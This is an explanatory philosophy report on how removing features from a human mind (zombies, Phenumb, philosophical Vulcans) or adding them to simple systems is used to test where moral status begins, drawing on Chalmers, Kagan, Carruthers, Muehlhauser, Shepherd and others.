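# Locating the threshold of moral status by removing features from a human mind or adding them to a simple one

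## Moral status and the two ways of testing for its threshold

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Most people think an adult human has moral status, a dog has some and a cup has none. Smashing a cup can be wrong, but the person wronged is its owner. Philosophers call a being with moral status a moral patient, and they disagree about what it takes to be one. The answer affects how people ought to treat fetuses, unconscious patients and farm animals. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) adds newer candidates, including lab-grown brain tissue and artificial intelligence.

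Ordinary cases don't help much in identifying which features give a being moral status, because the features that might matter tend to occur together. An adult human, for example, thinks, feels, wants things and belongs to the human species. So philosophers imagine beings that have some of these features without the others. Some start with a human mind and remove features, while others start with something very simple and add them. Both are looking for the threshold, the point in the series where moral status, or full moral status, begins.

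### Full and partial moral status

The definition requires that a being matter morally for its own sake. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out that such a reason gives animals no moral status, because its purpose is to protect humans.

Moral status may also come in degrees. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, says that a being has full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way. A being with partial moral status matters to some lesser extent, and most people would put dogs in this category. Full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even when others would benefit. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help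 it and a strong reason to treat it fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the contrasting example of a farmer, who need not worry about fairness when he divides food between his cows and his chickens. "Full" refers to the human level, and some beings could conceivably rank higher.

Nearly everyone would save a person rather than a rabbit if they could save only one, but that doesn't show that the person has higher moral status, because the person may simply have more to lose. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, philosophers with quite different theories, both think that death is far worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. Many of the imaginary cases about moral status are also questions about whom to save or kill, so the same doubt can arise about them.

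### The features that might matter

A being is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives an example from his teens. He would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing a basketball and notice only when the play ended, perhaps five seconds later. The rush of pain he then felt was conscious, but whatever his nervous system did about the injury before that was not conscious, as far as he knows.

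Affect is experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure, pain, joy or distress. Much experience seems to have little or no affect, like the feel of one's fingers on a keyboard. Agency is having goals and acting to reach them, and it may occur without consciousness. A dog that brings its lead to the door has agency, and very probably consciousness and affect. A chess program arguably has a little agency and nothing else, and the cup has none of the three.

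Some writers use "sentience" for consciousness in general and others only for affect, so Chalmers separates two views. According to consciousness sentientism, a being matters for its own sake if and only if it is capable of being conscious. Affective sentientism is the same claim about the capacity for affect.

Those are two of the main proposals about what moral status depends on. The wider list looks roughly like this:

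- Consciousness of any kind. Chalmers is sympathetic to this view, though he doesn't find it obvious.
- Affect. Jeremy Bentham's question about animals in 1789 was whether they can suffer, and Singer made the capacity for suffering and enjoyment a precondition of having interests at all.
- Rational agency. For Kant this was the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning. Later writers have proposed self-awareness, planning for the future, or the ability to value things. These are usually proposals about full moral status, and their main difficulty is that infants have few or none of the capacities.
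- Desires, or interests more broadly. A being that wants something can lose out. If "interests" covers anything that can go well or badly for a living thing, plants have them as well.
- The potential to develop the more sophisticated capacities. This brings infants in, and usually early fetuses too. Joel Feinberg's objection was that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army.
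- Group membership, for instance belonging to the human species or to any species whose typical members can reason. Critics ask why an individual who lacks the important capacities should get moral status from relatives who have them.

Philosophers often combine these criteria, using one for partial moral status and a more demanding one for full moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing account fully captures the common belief that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status while most animals do not.

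### Removing features and adding them

In this report, a thought experiment is top-down if it removes a feature from a human-level mind to see whether moral status survives, and bottom-up if it adds a feature to a simple system to see whether moral status appears. These tests best suit the first four criteria on the list, because those criteria concern what a mind is like now. Potential and group membership are harder to test this way. For example, a human without consciousness is still a member of the human species.

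Both procedures have precedents in thought experiments that tested claims about the mind rather than moral status. The medieval Persian philosopher Avicenna used subtraction when he imagined a man created in mid-air who sees and touches nothing but would still affirm that he exists. Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, take his point to be that a relation to the body is not part of the soul's essence. In 1754 the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac used addition. He imagined a statue with a mind but no ideas and considered its senses separately, beginning with smell, to show that all mental operations come from sensation (Enlightenment Revolution, *Condillac, Etienne Bonnot de*).

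Applied to moral status, the two procedures have four possible outcomes:

- Moral status survives the removal of a feature. The feature is then not necessary. Chalmers imagines a conscious being much like a human but with no affect at all, judges that it would matter about as much as a human does, and concludes that affect is not necessary.
- Moral status disappears with the feature. The feature is then necessary given what remains. If a "zombie", a being as like a human as possible but without consciousness, doesn't matter for its own sake, then intelligence and human behaviour are not enough without consciousness.
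- Moral status appears when someone adds a feature. The feature is then sufficient given the base. Take a blob on the ocean floor and let it consciously think: Chalmers is inclined to say that it now has moral status.
- Nothing appears. The feature is then not sufficient on that base. Declan Smithies, a defender of affective sentientism, gives the blob only an occasional experience of brightness and judges that it still has no moral status.

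Some of these conclusions generalize further than others. A single moral patient without affect is enough to refute the claim that every moral patient has affect, and a single conscious being without moral status would refute the claim that consciousness always brings it. The other two results support conclusions only about the case tested. Suppose somebody imagines an animal that can feel but cannot think, removes its capacity for feeling, and judges that its moral status has gone. Feeling was necessary for that animal's moral status, but it may not be necessary for a being that can think, because thought might be sufficient instead. Likewise, a feature that gives one system moral status when added may not do so for a system that lacks another feature the first one had.

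This matters for both kinds of sentientism because each is an "if and only if" claim, and a given case usually bears on only half of it. The being without affect is a counterexample to the "only if" half of affective sentientism. It doesn't count against the claim that affect is enough for moral status, which Chalmers accepts. Smithies's blob is a possible counterexample to the "if" half of consciousness sentientism, but someone could agree with him about the blob and still hold that nothing without consciousness has moral status.

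It also matters whether a test is for full moral status or for any moral status at all. A being that loses a feature might drop from full to partial status, and a writer who asks only whether it "still matters" will miss the drop. Similarly, someone who says they would save a human before a zombie doesn't weigh the two equally, but may still give the zombie some weight.

### Thresholds within a feature

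So far we have treated features as either present or absent, but most of the proposed features come in degrees. Some animals plan further ahead than others, and people differ in how much they feel. A theory that rests moral status on such a feature has to specify how much is enough. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises the difficulty of explaining why moral status would require some capacity to degree 5 rather than degree 4.

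The usual reply is that the threshold is vague: some degrees of the feature are clearly enough, others are clearly too low, and for those in between there is no fact about whether they are enough, so even knowing everything about a being would not settle the question. The paper rejects this reply because it distinguishes vagueness from arbitrariness, which is the lack of a good reason to put the threshold at one level rather than another. It argues that crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference, so that large differences in moral status depend mainly on how far a being is from it. Others avoid a cut-off for full moral status by letting status rise with the feature, but then people with more of the feature seem to matter more than people with less, which few want to accept.

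The features themselves may also lack sharp boundaries. Muehlhauser expects that once scientists understand consciousness, they will find no clear line between beings that have a little of it and beings that have none. If he is right, a series of cases can at best locate a region where moral status begins. A test that adds or removes a whole capacity in one step can't locate even that region, because it can't show how much of the capacity made the difference.

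### Whether a being has a feature, and whether the feature matters

A judgment about a case can conflate whether the being has some feature, such as consciousness, with whether having that feature makes a moral difference.

Research on real patients shows that whether someone is conscious is a separate question from what moral status they have. People in a persistent vegetative state may be awake but show no response to their name or to anything they see. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put one such patient in a brain scanner and asked the patient to imagine playing tennis and then visiting every room at home. The scans looked just like those of healthy volunteers. Shepherd and Levy, in *Consciousness and Morality*, report that very many people took this as evidence that such patients have a higher moral status than anyone had thought. But the scans are evidence only about consciousness.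 The conclusion about moral status also requires the premise that consciousness matters, which people seem to have assumed without prompting.

A critic can resist at either point. Neil Levy doubts that following instructions is strong enough evidence of consciousness in patients who are otherwise unresponsive. Separately, he thinks that a serious interest in staying alive depends mostly on having information available for reasoning and planning, and much less on subjective experience. Either doubt could explain why he is unmoved by the scans, so his reaction alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

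Muehlhauser tries to separate consciousness from moral concern by refusing to define consciousness as whatever mental processes he cares about. He gives rainbow trout a 60% chance of being conscious, as defined by human examples, and a 70% chance of being conscious in a way he would care about. For one species of crab, the figures are 7% and 20%. He admits that the numbers are "made-up", but they reflect his suspicion that the kind of consciousness he cares about is somewhat broader than the kind defined by human examples.

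In a thought experiment, the author settles the first question by stipulating that the being feels nothing, or has only a particular feeling, but readers may not manage to accept this. Somebody who hears about a robot that screams but feels no pain may still half-suspect that it does feel pain, and the judgment that it matters then partly reflects a doubt about the facts. The opposite mistake is also possible. Muehlhauser describes a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. His first reaction was that a creature so "nonchalant" couldn't be conscious, but he adds that this may be what a crab in agony looks like.

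### What an intuition is evidence of

Even when the facts about a being are clear and the reader accepts them, the reader still has to judge whether it matters morally. This judgment is usually an intuition, meaning it seems right to the reader before any argument for it. Philosophers treat such judgments as evidence, but what they are evidence of depends on one's view of morality.

A moral realist thinks that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone values. For a realist, an intuition about a case is evidence about those facts, though it can be wrong, and some intuitions deserve more trust than others. Chalmers doesn't commit himself to realism here, but he reports that his own intuition is strong when the choice is between one human and one zombie, somewhat weaker when it is between one human and five zombies, and quite unclear when it is between a chicken and a planet of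 zombies.

Muehlhauser, who is not a realist of this kind, treats his judgment that a being is a moral patient as a forecast of what he would value if he knew more and had more time to consider the arguments. His present intuitions are data for that forecast, but they come partly from his moral principles and partly from error, such as an inborn disgust at spiders that he doesn't endorse. He compares the task to fitting a curve to noisy measurements, where a curve that passes through every point is usually a bad one. He is therefore willing to discount an intuition if he has reason to distrust its source, and he asks how a practice would strike him in a world where everybody already took it for granted. He would also like to make forecasts he can check, such as what he will think of a case in two months. The full procedure is laborious, and he says he used only a small part of it for the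 judgments he reports.

Intuitions can mislead on either view, so the practical advice is much the same, which is to vary the case, look for distortions, and avoid relying too much on one reaction. The views differ on how to interpret disagreement. Chalmers is confident that a conscious being without affect would have moral status. Muehlhauser imagines his own life with goals and plans but no good or bad feelings, and guesses that he would see no moral value in it. A realist has to say that at least one of these reactions is mistaken. On Muehlhauser's account, each man could be forecasting his own values correctly. He expects people's values to converge somewhat as they think longer and learn more, but not enough for all his readers to end up with the same values, so they might also end up with different thresholds.

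## A human without consciousness: the zombie cases

One top-down test removes consciousness from a human being, leaving a philosophical zombie. The zombie goes to work, argues with its brother and says its tooth hurts, but it experiences nothing. If it still has moral status, moral status doesn't require consciousness.

### Which zombies are possible

Chalmers lets readers pick whichever version of the zombie they find conceivable. The most extreme version is an atom-for-atom copy of a human, but without consciousness. Such a copy is possible only if the physical facts about a brain don't determine whether its owner is conscious. Materialists think they do, so they hold that anything with a human's exact brain has a human's experience. Some of them add that the description of the copy contains no contradiction, which may be all a thought experiment needs.

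A functional duplicate has parts that do the same jobs as the parts of a human brain but may be made of something else, such as silicon. This version needs a weaker assumption, which is that functionalism is false about consciousness. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A materialist who thinks that only living tissue can produce experience could accept that the silicon duplicate is a zombie. A merely behavioural duplicate needs an even weaker assumption. It acts like a human but may work quite differently inside, so even a functionalist can agree that it isn't conscious.

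The last version is a non-conscious system that is as much like an ordinary human as possible. Almost everyone can accept that such a system is possible, but how human it would be depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Derek Shiller, in *The value of consciousness as a pivotal question*, and some of his readers discuss how it would have to differ from a human. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious if its specialised parts communicate through a central store of information. On that theory, a robot whose parts passed the same information directly to each other would not be conscious. Other theories make consciousness depend on representing one's own mental states. One reader points out that a robot without such representations might not say yes when asked whether she cared about her child.

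That robot lacks self-knowledge as well as consciousness. If she seems not to matter, either lack could be the reason. The physical duplicate avoids this problem because it lacks only consciousness, but it is the version whose possibility philosophers dispute most. Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, doubts that zombies are conceivable but grants them for the sake of argument.

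### One human, five zombies and a chicken

Chalmers tests the zombie's moral status with a trolley problem. A bystander must choose which of two tracks a runaway trolley will take. A conscious human lies on one track and five zombies lie on the other. The bystander should ignore any good that the zombies might do for others.

Given a choice between saving one human and saving five zombies, Chalmers would save the human, and he says this intuition is common but not universal. If each zombie had full moral status, five of them should normally outweigh one human, so the choice suggests that zombies lack full status. They could still have partial status. Assuming that the moral weight of lives simply adds up, the choice implies only that a zombie counts for less than a fifth as much as a human.

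Chalmers offers people who would save the five zombies a second choice, between one human and one zombie. Saving the human suggests that consciousness counts for something. Someone who thinks the two options are equally good seems to believe that consciousness adds nothing to the features the human and the zombie share. Chalmers would save the human here too.

However, the one-to-one choice is weak evidence about moral status. As with the person and the rabbit, the human may just have more to lose, namely years of enjoyment that the zombie would never have. This could also explain the five-to-one case, but only if the difference in what they lose is large enough to outweigh four extra deaths.

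The third choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of humanoid zombies. If the bystander should save the chicken, that suggests zombies have no moral status, since even a little status for each would presumably add up to more than one chicken's. If the bystander should save the planet, that suggests they have at least partial status. People disagree widely about this case. Chalmers has no clear intuition about it but is somewhat inclined to think that zombies don't matter. In practice, though, he would kill the chicken, even if he were certain that the zombies had no experience.

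### How much a small doubt can do

Part of his explanation is moral uncertainty. He isn't sure that consciousness is necessary for moral status, and with a planet at stake he doesn't want to risk being wrong.

Suppose that a chicken's life has a value of 1, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken and otherwise it doesn't matter at all. Each zombie then has an expected value of 1/1000, so a thousand zombies have the same expected value as one chicken, and any larger group has more. A planet of eight billion zombies has the expected value of eight million chickens. One chicken would have more expected value than that planet only if the chance that zombies matter were below one in eight billion.

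This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that people should act on expected value. The second assumption is more questionable than it seems, because either all the zombies matter or none of them does. At these odds, there is a 99.9% chance that saving the planet achieves nothing of moral value while a chicken dies. Some people will refuse to let a 0.1% chance decide what they should do.

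Anyone who accepts the calculation can save the planet of zombies while being almost sure that zombies have no moral status, so this choice is weak evidence of their view of zombies. The five-to-one case is much less sensitive to doubt, because the calculation favors saving the five zombies only if the chance that a zombie matters as much as a human is above 20%. A person who put that chance at 5% would save one human over five zombies and a planet of zombies over a chicken, without inconsistency.

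Another explanation Chalmers considers is that features other than consciousness may matter. Zombies arguably have intelligence, rationality and agency, which might give them partial status. Many people believe that a tree or a forest matters somewhat in its own right, and if a tree can have partial status without consciousness, presumably a zombie can too. He concludes that there is a strong intuitive case that consciousness matters a great deal, and a somewhat weaker one that moral status requires it. He doesn't think it unreasonable to hold that a being without consciousness can have partial or perhaps even full status.

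### Kagan's robots

Shelly Kagan goes further in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), where he holds that a being matters for its own sake if it can feel or if it is an agent. His main example, which Shiller quotes at length, is a civilization of robots that evolved naturally on another planet. They reproduce, and they have families, friends, nations, literature and music. They make complicated plans and act on them. But scientists have found, correctly, that the robots have no experience of any kind.

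In an example of Kagan's, a scientist from Earth captures a small robot and is about to cut it open to see what is inside, despite its protests. The robot's mother begs the scientist not to kill it and angrily insists that nobody has the right to treat her child as a mere thing. Kagan has no doubt that cutting the robot open would be "morally horrendous". He thinks the robots matter morally because they are agents with plans and hopes for their own lives.

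If he is right about the case, consciousness isn't necessary for moral status. Uriah Kriegel, whose reply Shepherd quotes, disagrees. Kriegel objects that the story is full of words for experience, such as "desperately" and "angry", and that it relies on readers automatically projecting feelings onto anything that behaves as the mother does. Without these influences, he thinks, nobody could believe that rearranging some metal plates harms them. But his description isn't neutral either, since one could also describe brain surgery as rearranging some wet tissue.

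François Kammerer, who argues that consciousness as philosophers usually conceive of it is an illusion, objects instead that even if it is wrong to dissect the child, the case doesn't show that agency is the reason. Kagan has also given the robots families, art, culture and social relationships, and any of these could explain the reaction.

Kammerer's objection seems right, and the additional features could affect the judgment in more than one way. Having relationships may help give the child moral status, or the dissection may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the child's status, as it would be wrong to burn the only copy of a civilization's music. A cleaner test of agency would use a solitary robot that has plans but no parents, art or language. We can't infer from Kagan's verdict about the child whether that robot has moral status.

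Shepherd, in *Non-human moral status*, describes a case with fewer additions. A being like Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, isn't conscious, but it has a limited lifespan and badly wants to spend it putting certain other people in a position to succeed. Shepherd thinks it would be wrong to interfere arbitrarily, and that the being therefore has some moral status. No mother pleads for its life in this case. However, its aims are admirable, and Shepherd says their moral quality makes the interference wrong, so the case doesn't isolate agency either. It is further complicated if the people the being wants to help are ordinary humans, because interfering would then be bad for them.

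Kagan's example also involves more agency than his theory requires. His robots are as sophisticated as humans, but he thinks that even fairly minimal agency is enough for moral status. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes several levels of agency that might be enough without consciousness. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and a rational agent can assess them. The robots presumably do all of this, so a judgment about them is no evidence about the moral status of a being that can only pursue goals.

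### Whether readers can imagine a zombie

Kriegel's complaint applies to zombies in general, and some readers do keep imagining them as conscious. One of Shiller's readers said he found the robot case hard to entertain and that his intuitive reaction was to ask how the robots could not be conscious.

The same reader tried to remove the difficulty with a more concrete case. People with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. In his example, a child with this condition has learned to act as if pain were unpleasant, so convincingly that a stranger couldn't tell. This child and an ordinary child both need surgery, and there are only enough painkillers for one. The reader thinks the ordinary child should get them all, however much the other child cries. He suspects that people find this easier to accept than the dissection of the robot because they understand what the child lacks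 but have to take the scientists' word about the robots.

Shiller replied that the cases also differ because the child is only pretending to mind the pain, while the robots care about each other as much as unconscious things can. If the child desperately wanted the painkillers and would give up other things to get them, Shiller would find the case less clear. So the comparison doesn't settle whether people protect the robot because they can't believe it has no experience or because they think its goals matter.

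People who unwittingly imagine zombies as conscious will give them too much weight. This mistake could explain why people protect Kagan's robot child or save the planet of zombies, so those judgments are the ones to distrust. It can't explain why so many people save one human over five zombies. Imagining the zombies properly would, if anything, make them favour the human more strongly.

Kagan's case is especially vulnerable because the scientist's only reason for dissecting the child is curiosity, so even a small suspicion that the child can feel is enough to make it wrong, just as a small doubt is enough to save the planet of zombies. Another of Shiller's readers suggests a choice in which both options have a serious drawback. A disease will kill thousands of robot children, and finding the cure requires dissecting either a robot that isn't conscious or one that definitely is. Most people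 would probably dissect the robot that isn't conscious. But that would show only that consciousness has some moral weight, as in the one-to-one trolley case.

People may also be reluctant to dissect the child for reasons unrelated to its moral status. Cutting up something that screams could be traumatic and could make the scientist more callous toward beings that do feel. Like Kant's reason for not being cruel to animals, these reasons don't give the robot moral status.

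Readers can also make the opposite mistake and remove too much of the mind. One would dissect the child because, he says, the mother has no mental state to change. But Kagan's robots are supposed to have goals and preferences, so this reader may have removed more than the case asked him to. Shepherd thinks the mistake is natural. People who try to imagine a zombie usually picture their own stream of consciousness and then imagine it gone. They know from introspection what is valuable in their conscious lives, but they have no such access to anything unconscious. When they find nothing valuable in what remains, they conclude that nothing valuable is there. Shepherd calls this an argument from human ignorance. Shepherd's explanation weakens the intuition that zombies don't matter, but it isn't evidence that they do.

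Shiller predicted that most people who met the robots would feel compelled to grant them basic rights. A reader answered that he was fine with dissecting the child, and so was his wife when he told her the story. Shiller agreed that how most people would react is an empirical question, but added that what people say about the case may differ from what they would do with the mother in front of them.

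### Moral status from agency or desire

Because the cases leave so much room for doubt, philosophers who reject the consciousness requirement also give reasons why a zombie might matter morally, though they disagree about the reasons.

In *Agential value*, Nicolas Delon argues that all agents have welfare and therefore moral status, whether or not they can feel. Delon accepts the common assumption that a being has moral status only if its life can go well or badly for it, but denies that this requires experience. On this view, something can be good for an agent because it advances the agent's aims, or because it involves planning, exploring or playing.

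In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) says he thinks nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no capacity for affect. But he argues that such a being could still have moral status if it were autonomous. His example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges her reasons fairly accurately, knows the relevant facts, and has not been manipulated. Mogensen thinks people owe her respect for her authority over her own life, even if nothing could make that life better for her.

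Mogensen argues that a being can have moral status without welfare, but he leaves open whether it can have moral status without consciousness. He points out that autonomy itself requires consciousness on some plausible views, and if one of these is true, no zombie could be like Artemis.

Moral status without consciousness might also protect a being against only some kinds of treatment. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, whom Shepherd quotes, say that an AI that can't feel pain has no right not to be caused pain, but might still have a right to freedom because it could use information to make choices and pursue goals. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists further possibilities, including theories on which what matters is satisfying desires or perfecting one's capacities. It also mentions access consciousness, which a mental state has if it is available for the direct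 control of thought and action. A functional duplicate of a human would have many such states.

All of these proposals assume that a zombie can have real desires and goals, which some philosophers deny. Declan Smithies argues that thoughts can play a rational role only if they are available to introspection, which requires consciousness, or are at least suitably related to conscious states. On his view, a zombie doesn't think. Shepherd replies that humans seem to have unconscious beliefs and intentions that guide their reasoning. Marc Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, makes agency the basis of moral status but also holds that the capacities for agency and sentience entail each other, which would rule out Kagan's robots. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers whether a being without sentience could have an effective desire to act justly. Only some theories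 of desire imply that it couldn't, and the paper concludes that the competing theories can't settle the question.

Even if zombies have desires, satisfying them may not matter. Shiller imagines a person with an unconscious desire to be near the ocean, who accepts every invitation to the beach but never longs for it and is no happier there. Satisfying this desire seems to count for little. Peter Carruthers suggests this may be because conscious people identify only with their conscious desires, so an unconscious one seems to belong to somebody else. A zombie would have no conscious desires to compare its unconscious ones with.

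Another of Shiller's arguments depends on what consciousness is. If it is something over and above the physical world, it could easily have a special moral importance. If it is just one way of organizing information, such as a global workspace, it is hard to see why a slightly different arrangement should make a being worthless. One of his readers asked in response why anyone would have identified that arrangement as consciousness in the first place if it isn't special.

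Chalmers and Shepherd disagree about whether consciousness affects the value of agency. Chalmers believes that a conscious being without affect, which he calls a Vulcan, has moral status. That judgment is appealing partly because Vulcans have goals and projects, but Shepherd points out that zombies have them too. Chalmers has written that with a zombie there is arguably "no one home to mistreat", but Shepherd thinks that a being with values, a personality and ambitions is someone. Luke Roelofs objects that people who empathize with a zombie are mistaken, because the zombie claims to feel things that it doesn't feel. Shepherd responds by imagining a zombie that makes no such claims and asks only for consideration of its plans.

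Chalmers could say that agency matters only in a conscious being. Shepherd finds this ad hoc, but it is close to what Chalmers believes. He has the intuition that desires without affect are enough for moral status in a conscious creature, but he lacks that intuition about a zombie. He tentatively suggests that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so consciousness makes it possible for friendship, knowledge and satisfied desires to have value for someone.

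Anyone who says that consciousness gives friendship, learning and virtue their value has to specify which kind of consciousness does so. Shiller imagines a creature that has friends, learns things and behaves virtuously, but whose only conscious experience is a constant, plain expanse of blue. This experience doesn't seem to make the creature's life any more valuable than a zombie's. If consciousness gives value to friendship, it presumably has to include some awareness of the friends.

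## A human without feeling: Phenumb and the philosophical Vulcan

A smaller subtraction removes some or all of a person's feelings but leaves the person conscious. It tests whether moral status requires affect, as affective sentientism claims. Phenumb and the philosophical Vulcan are easy to confuse, because both are conscious, intelligent beings who pursue goals without joy or disappointment. But the two cases remove different amounts of feeling, and only one of them could refute affective sentientism.

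### What each case removes

In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), Peter Carruthers describes a man called Phenumb, who talks, thinks and pursues goals much as other people do. He lacks only the feelings that normally go with satisfied and frustrated desires, so he feels no satisfaction when he reaches a goal and no regret when he fails. He still knows whether he has succeeded, and after a failure he often believes that something valuable to him has not come about. He can see and hear as vividly as anyone, and his pains can still feel like pains.

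Chalmers's philosophical Vulcan loses much more. It consciously perceives, thinks and acts, but it never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. It doesn't eat good food for enjoyment, and it shows neither anger nor joy, so its behaviour differs from a human's. It can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around it, and it is motivated by judging them to be important. It may even be self-interested. The name comes from *Star Trek*, but the Vulcans on television aren't philosophical Vulcans, because they can presumably feel bodily pain and pleasure, and they have emotions that they have learned to control.

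Carruthers says in a footnote that science fiction fans might think of Phenumb as a pure-blooded Vulcan. Chalmers more accurately calls him a partial one. The description of Phenumb allows that he finds a toothache unpleasant, and if he does, he has the capacity for affect. An affective sentientist can then agree that he has moral status. His case can show that a failed plan is bad for someone who feels nothing about the failure, which is a claim about harm. Only a full Vulcan, who has no capacity for affect, can be a counterexample to affective sentientism.

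### Thwarted agency as the harm

Carruthers was mainly interested in animals. On his theory, a mental state is conscious only if its owner can think about it, and he doubts that most animals can. He therefore asked whether sympathy for an animal would make sense if its pains and disappointments had no feel. His answer depends on what makes such states bad for whoever has them.

Carruthers begins with pain. The idea of a pure masochist, who welcomes the sensation of pain for its own sake, makes sense even if no such person exists. People who take certain kinds of morphine report that their pain feels exactly as it did before but no longer bothers them. Carruthers explains that pain signals travel along two nerve pathways, one responsible for the aversion and the other for the location and feel of the pain, and that the drug can suppress the first without affecting the second. He concludes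 that the sensation harms people only because they want not to have it, so the basic psychological harm is a frustrated desire.

He then argues that a frustrated desire harms someone only if they believe it has been frustrated. In his example, a woman pays for a statue of her late husband, then leaves Earth forever on a rocket with no radio. Months later, lightning destroys the statue. She wanted very much for it to stand, but she will never find out, so Carruthers thinks the lightning did her no harm.

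Learning of a failure usually hurts, so it is hard to tell whether the knowledge or the hurt is the harm. Phenumb knows when he has failed but isn't hurt by it. When he has struggled for something and failed, Carruthers thinks it is appropriate to feel sympathy for his unsatisfied desire, though not for anything he feels. Carruthers also thinks that if Phenumb begs for help with a project, people should feel some impulse to help, simply so that he gets what matters to him. He concludes that the harm in a frustrated desire lies almost entirely in "thwarted agency". He says "almost" because most people also want to avoid the unpleasant feelings that follow failure, so failing frustrates more of their desires than of Phenumb's.

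The evidence about pain is weaker than he suggests. Morphine does show that the bare sensation isn't what makes pain bad. But a patient who stops minding a pain has presumably lost both the desire to be rid of it and its unpleasantness. An affective sentientist can say that the harm the drug removes is the unpleasantness, which is affect. The masochist example is also inconclusive, because someone who welcomes a sensation may find it pleasant. Most of the argument therefore rests on the judgment about Phenumb.

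The last step extends the conclusion to desires that aren't conscious. Carruthers's example is Mary, who is trying to give up smoking. She badly wants a cigarette, but she also wants that desire to go unsatisfied. Sympathy for her craving can't be sympathy for this second desire, since the second desire is being fulfilled. Carruthers infers that only the simple desire matters, and an animal can have a simple desire without any thoughts about it. However, Mary's craving presumably feels unpleasant, so her case supports him only if he has already used Phenumb to show that the feeling is irrelevant.

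Carruthers argues that sympathy for an animal's unconscious disappointments would be appropriate, but he doesn't claim that anyone is obliged to feel it. He leaves open whether only conscious persons can demand sympathy. In *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004), he goes further and argues that suffering itself can occur without consciousness.

### An illusion of imagination

Carruthers tentatively defended the opposite view in an earlier book, but he now thinks a cognitive illusion makes it attractive. People usually sympathize with someone by imagining that person's state from the inside. Only conscious states can be imagined this way, so anyone who tries to imagine an unfelt frustration fails. They then mistake this limit of their imagination for evidence that nothing bad has happened.

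Muehlhauser changed his mind in the other direction. He at first agreed with Carruthers about Phenumb, but after reflection he leans toward thinking that Phenumb's kind of consciousness doesn't make him a moral patient if he has no affect at all. He allows that Phenumb might qualify on some other ground. A Phenumb with no affect is close to a Vulcan, whereas Carruthers's original Phenumb can still suffer from a toothache. The two men may therefore agree about the original.

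Muehlhauser quotes the passage about the illusion as a possible explanation of why people like him disagree with Carruthers, but it doesn't fit his case well. Carruthers predicts that people will fail to sympathize at first and can correct this once they understand its source, whereas Muehlhauser felt sympathy first and withdrew it later. He also didn't have to imagine anything unconscious, because the life without good or bad feelings that he pictured for himself was a conscious one, and people have some idea of what that would be like. The illusion better explains judgments about zombies, where it resembles Shepherd's argument from human ignorance.

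Muehlhauser tests his second thoughts with a case based on real patients. People with auto-activation deficit seem to be conscious in the normal way, but when the condition is at its worst they report almost no affect or motivation. One patient spent many days doing nothing without getting bored, and described his state as "a blank in my mind". Some can play a game if someone prompts them.

Muehlhauser imagines a patient called Joan, an avid chess player who has been asked to play a game and has just taken her opponent's queen. She can explain that the move helps her toward checkmate, her current goal, but she would report no glow of success. If she lost her own queen, she could say that her chances had fallen, but she would feel no disappointment. Muehlhauser's intuition is that nothing morally bad would have happened to her. He then supposes that she also has pain asymbolia, the condition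 in which pain is not unpleasant, and an equivalent condition for pleasure, and that she will never recover. Part of him still wants to say that her success matters, because she has goals and can talk about them, but on reflection he isn't sure he should endorse this impulse.

Joan is a poor substitute for Phenumb, though. Her condition takes away most of her motivation as well as her feelings. She wants to win only because someone asked her to play, and she might well stop if nobody prompted her to continue, whereas Phenumb struggles for his goals and begs for help with them. Losing a queen in a casual game also hardly matters morally, even when an ordinary player minds it. A fairer comparison would be a woman who has worked for thirty years on a proof, thinks it the most important thing in her life, and feels nothing when a fire destroys her notes. Someone who finds nothing bad in Joan's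 lost queen may judge that case differently.

### Vulcans on the trolley tracks

Chalmers applies the same sort of trolley problem to Vulcans as to zombies. He would save one human rather than five zombies, but he thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. In his book *Reality+*, he adds that it would obviously be wrong to kill a whole planet of Vulcans for the sake of one human.

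These choices differ in how much they prove. A Vulcan's life would outweigh an hour in the car if it had almost any moral weight, and a planet of Vulcans would be worth saving if each had a tiny amount. Even a small chance that Vulcans matter would justify both decisions. Saving five Vulcans over one human requires more, because if lives simply add up, it implies that each Vulcan counts for at least a fifth as much as a human. But as with the zombies, a chance above 20% that Vulcans matter as much as humans is enough to favour the five, so someone could save them and still think Vulcans probably have no moral status.

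Chalmers relies on a direct comparison between one human and one Vulcan to argue that a Vulcan has full moral status, which none of the three choices shows. He thinks killing the Vulcan is roughly as serious as killing the human, and far worse than killing a chicken or a tree. Affect might give a reason to spare the human over the Vulcan, for example if the human has a joyful future ahead, but that is compatible with equal status.

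Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, finds these intuitions strong but doesn't trust them. He thinks they come from confusing moral status with moral significance, which a thing can have because of its effects on others. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten a commute, though neither has moral status. Vulcans might matter in the same indirect way, because beings with feelings value them.

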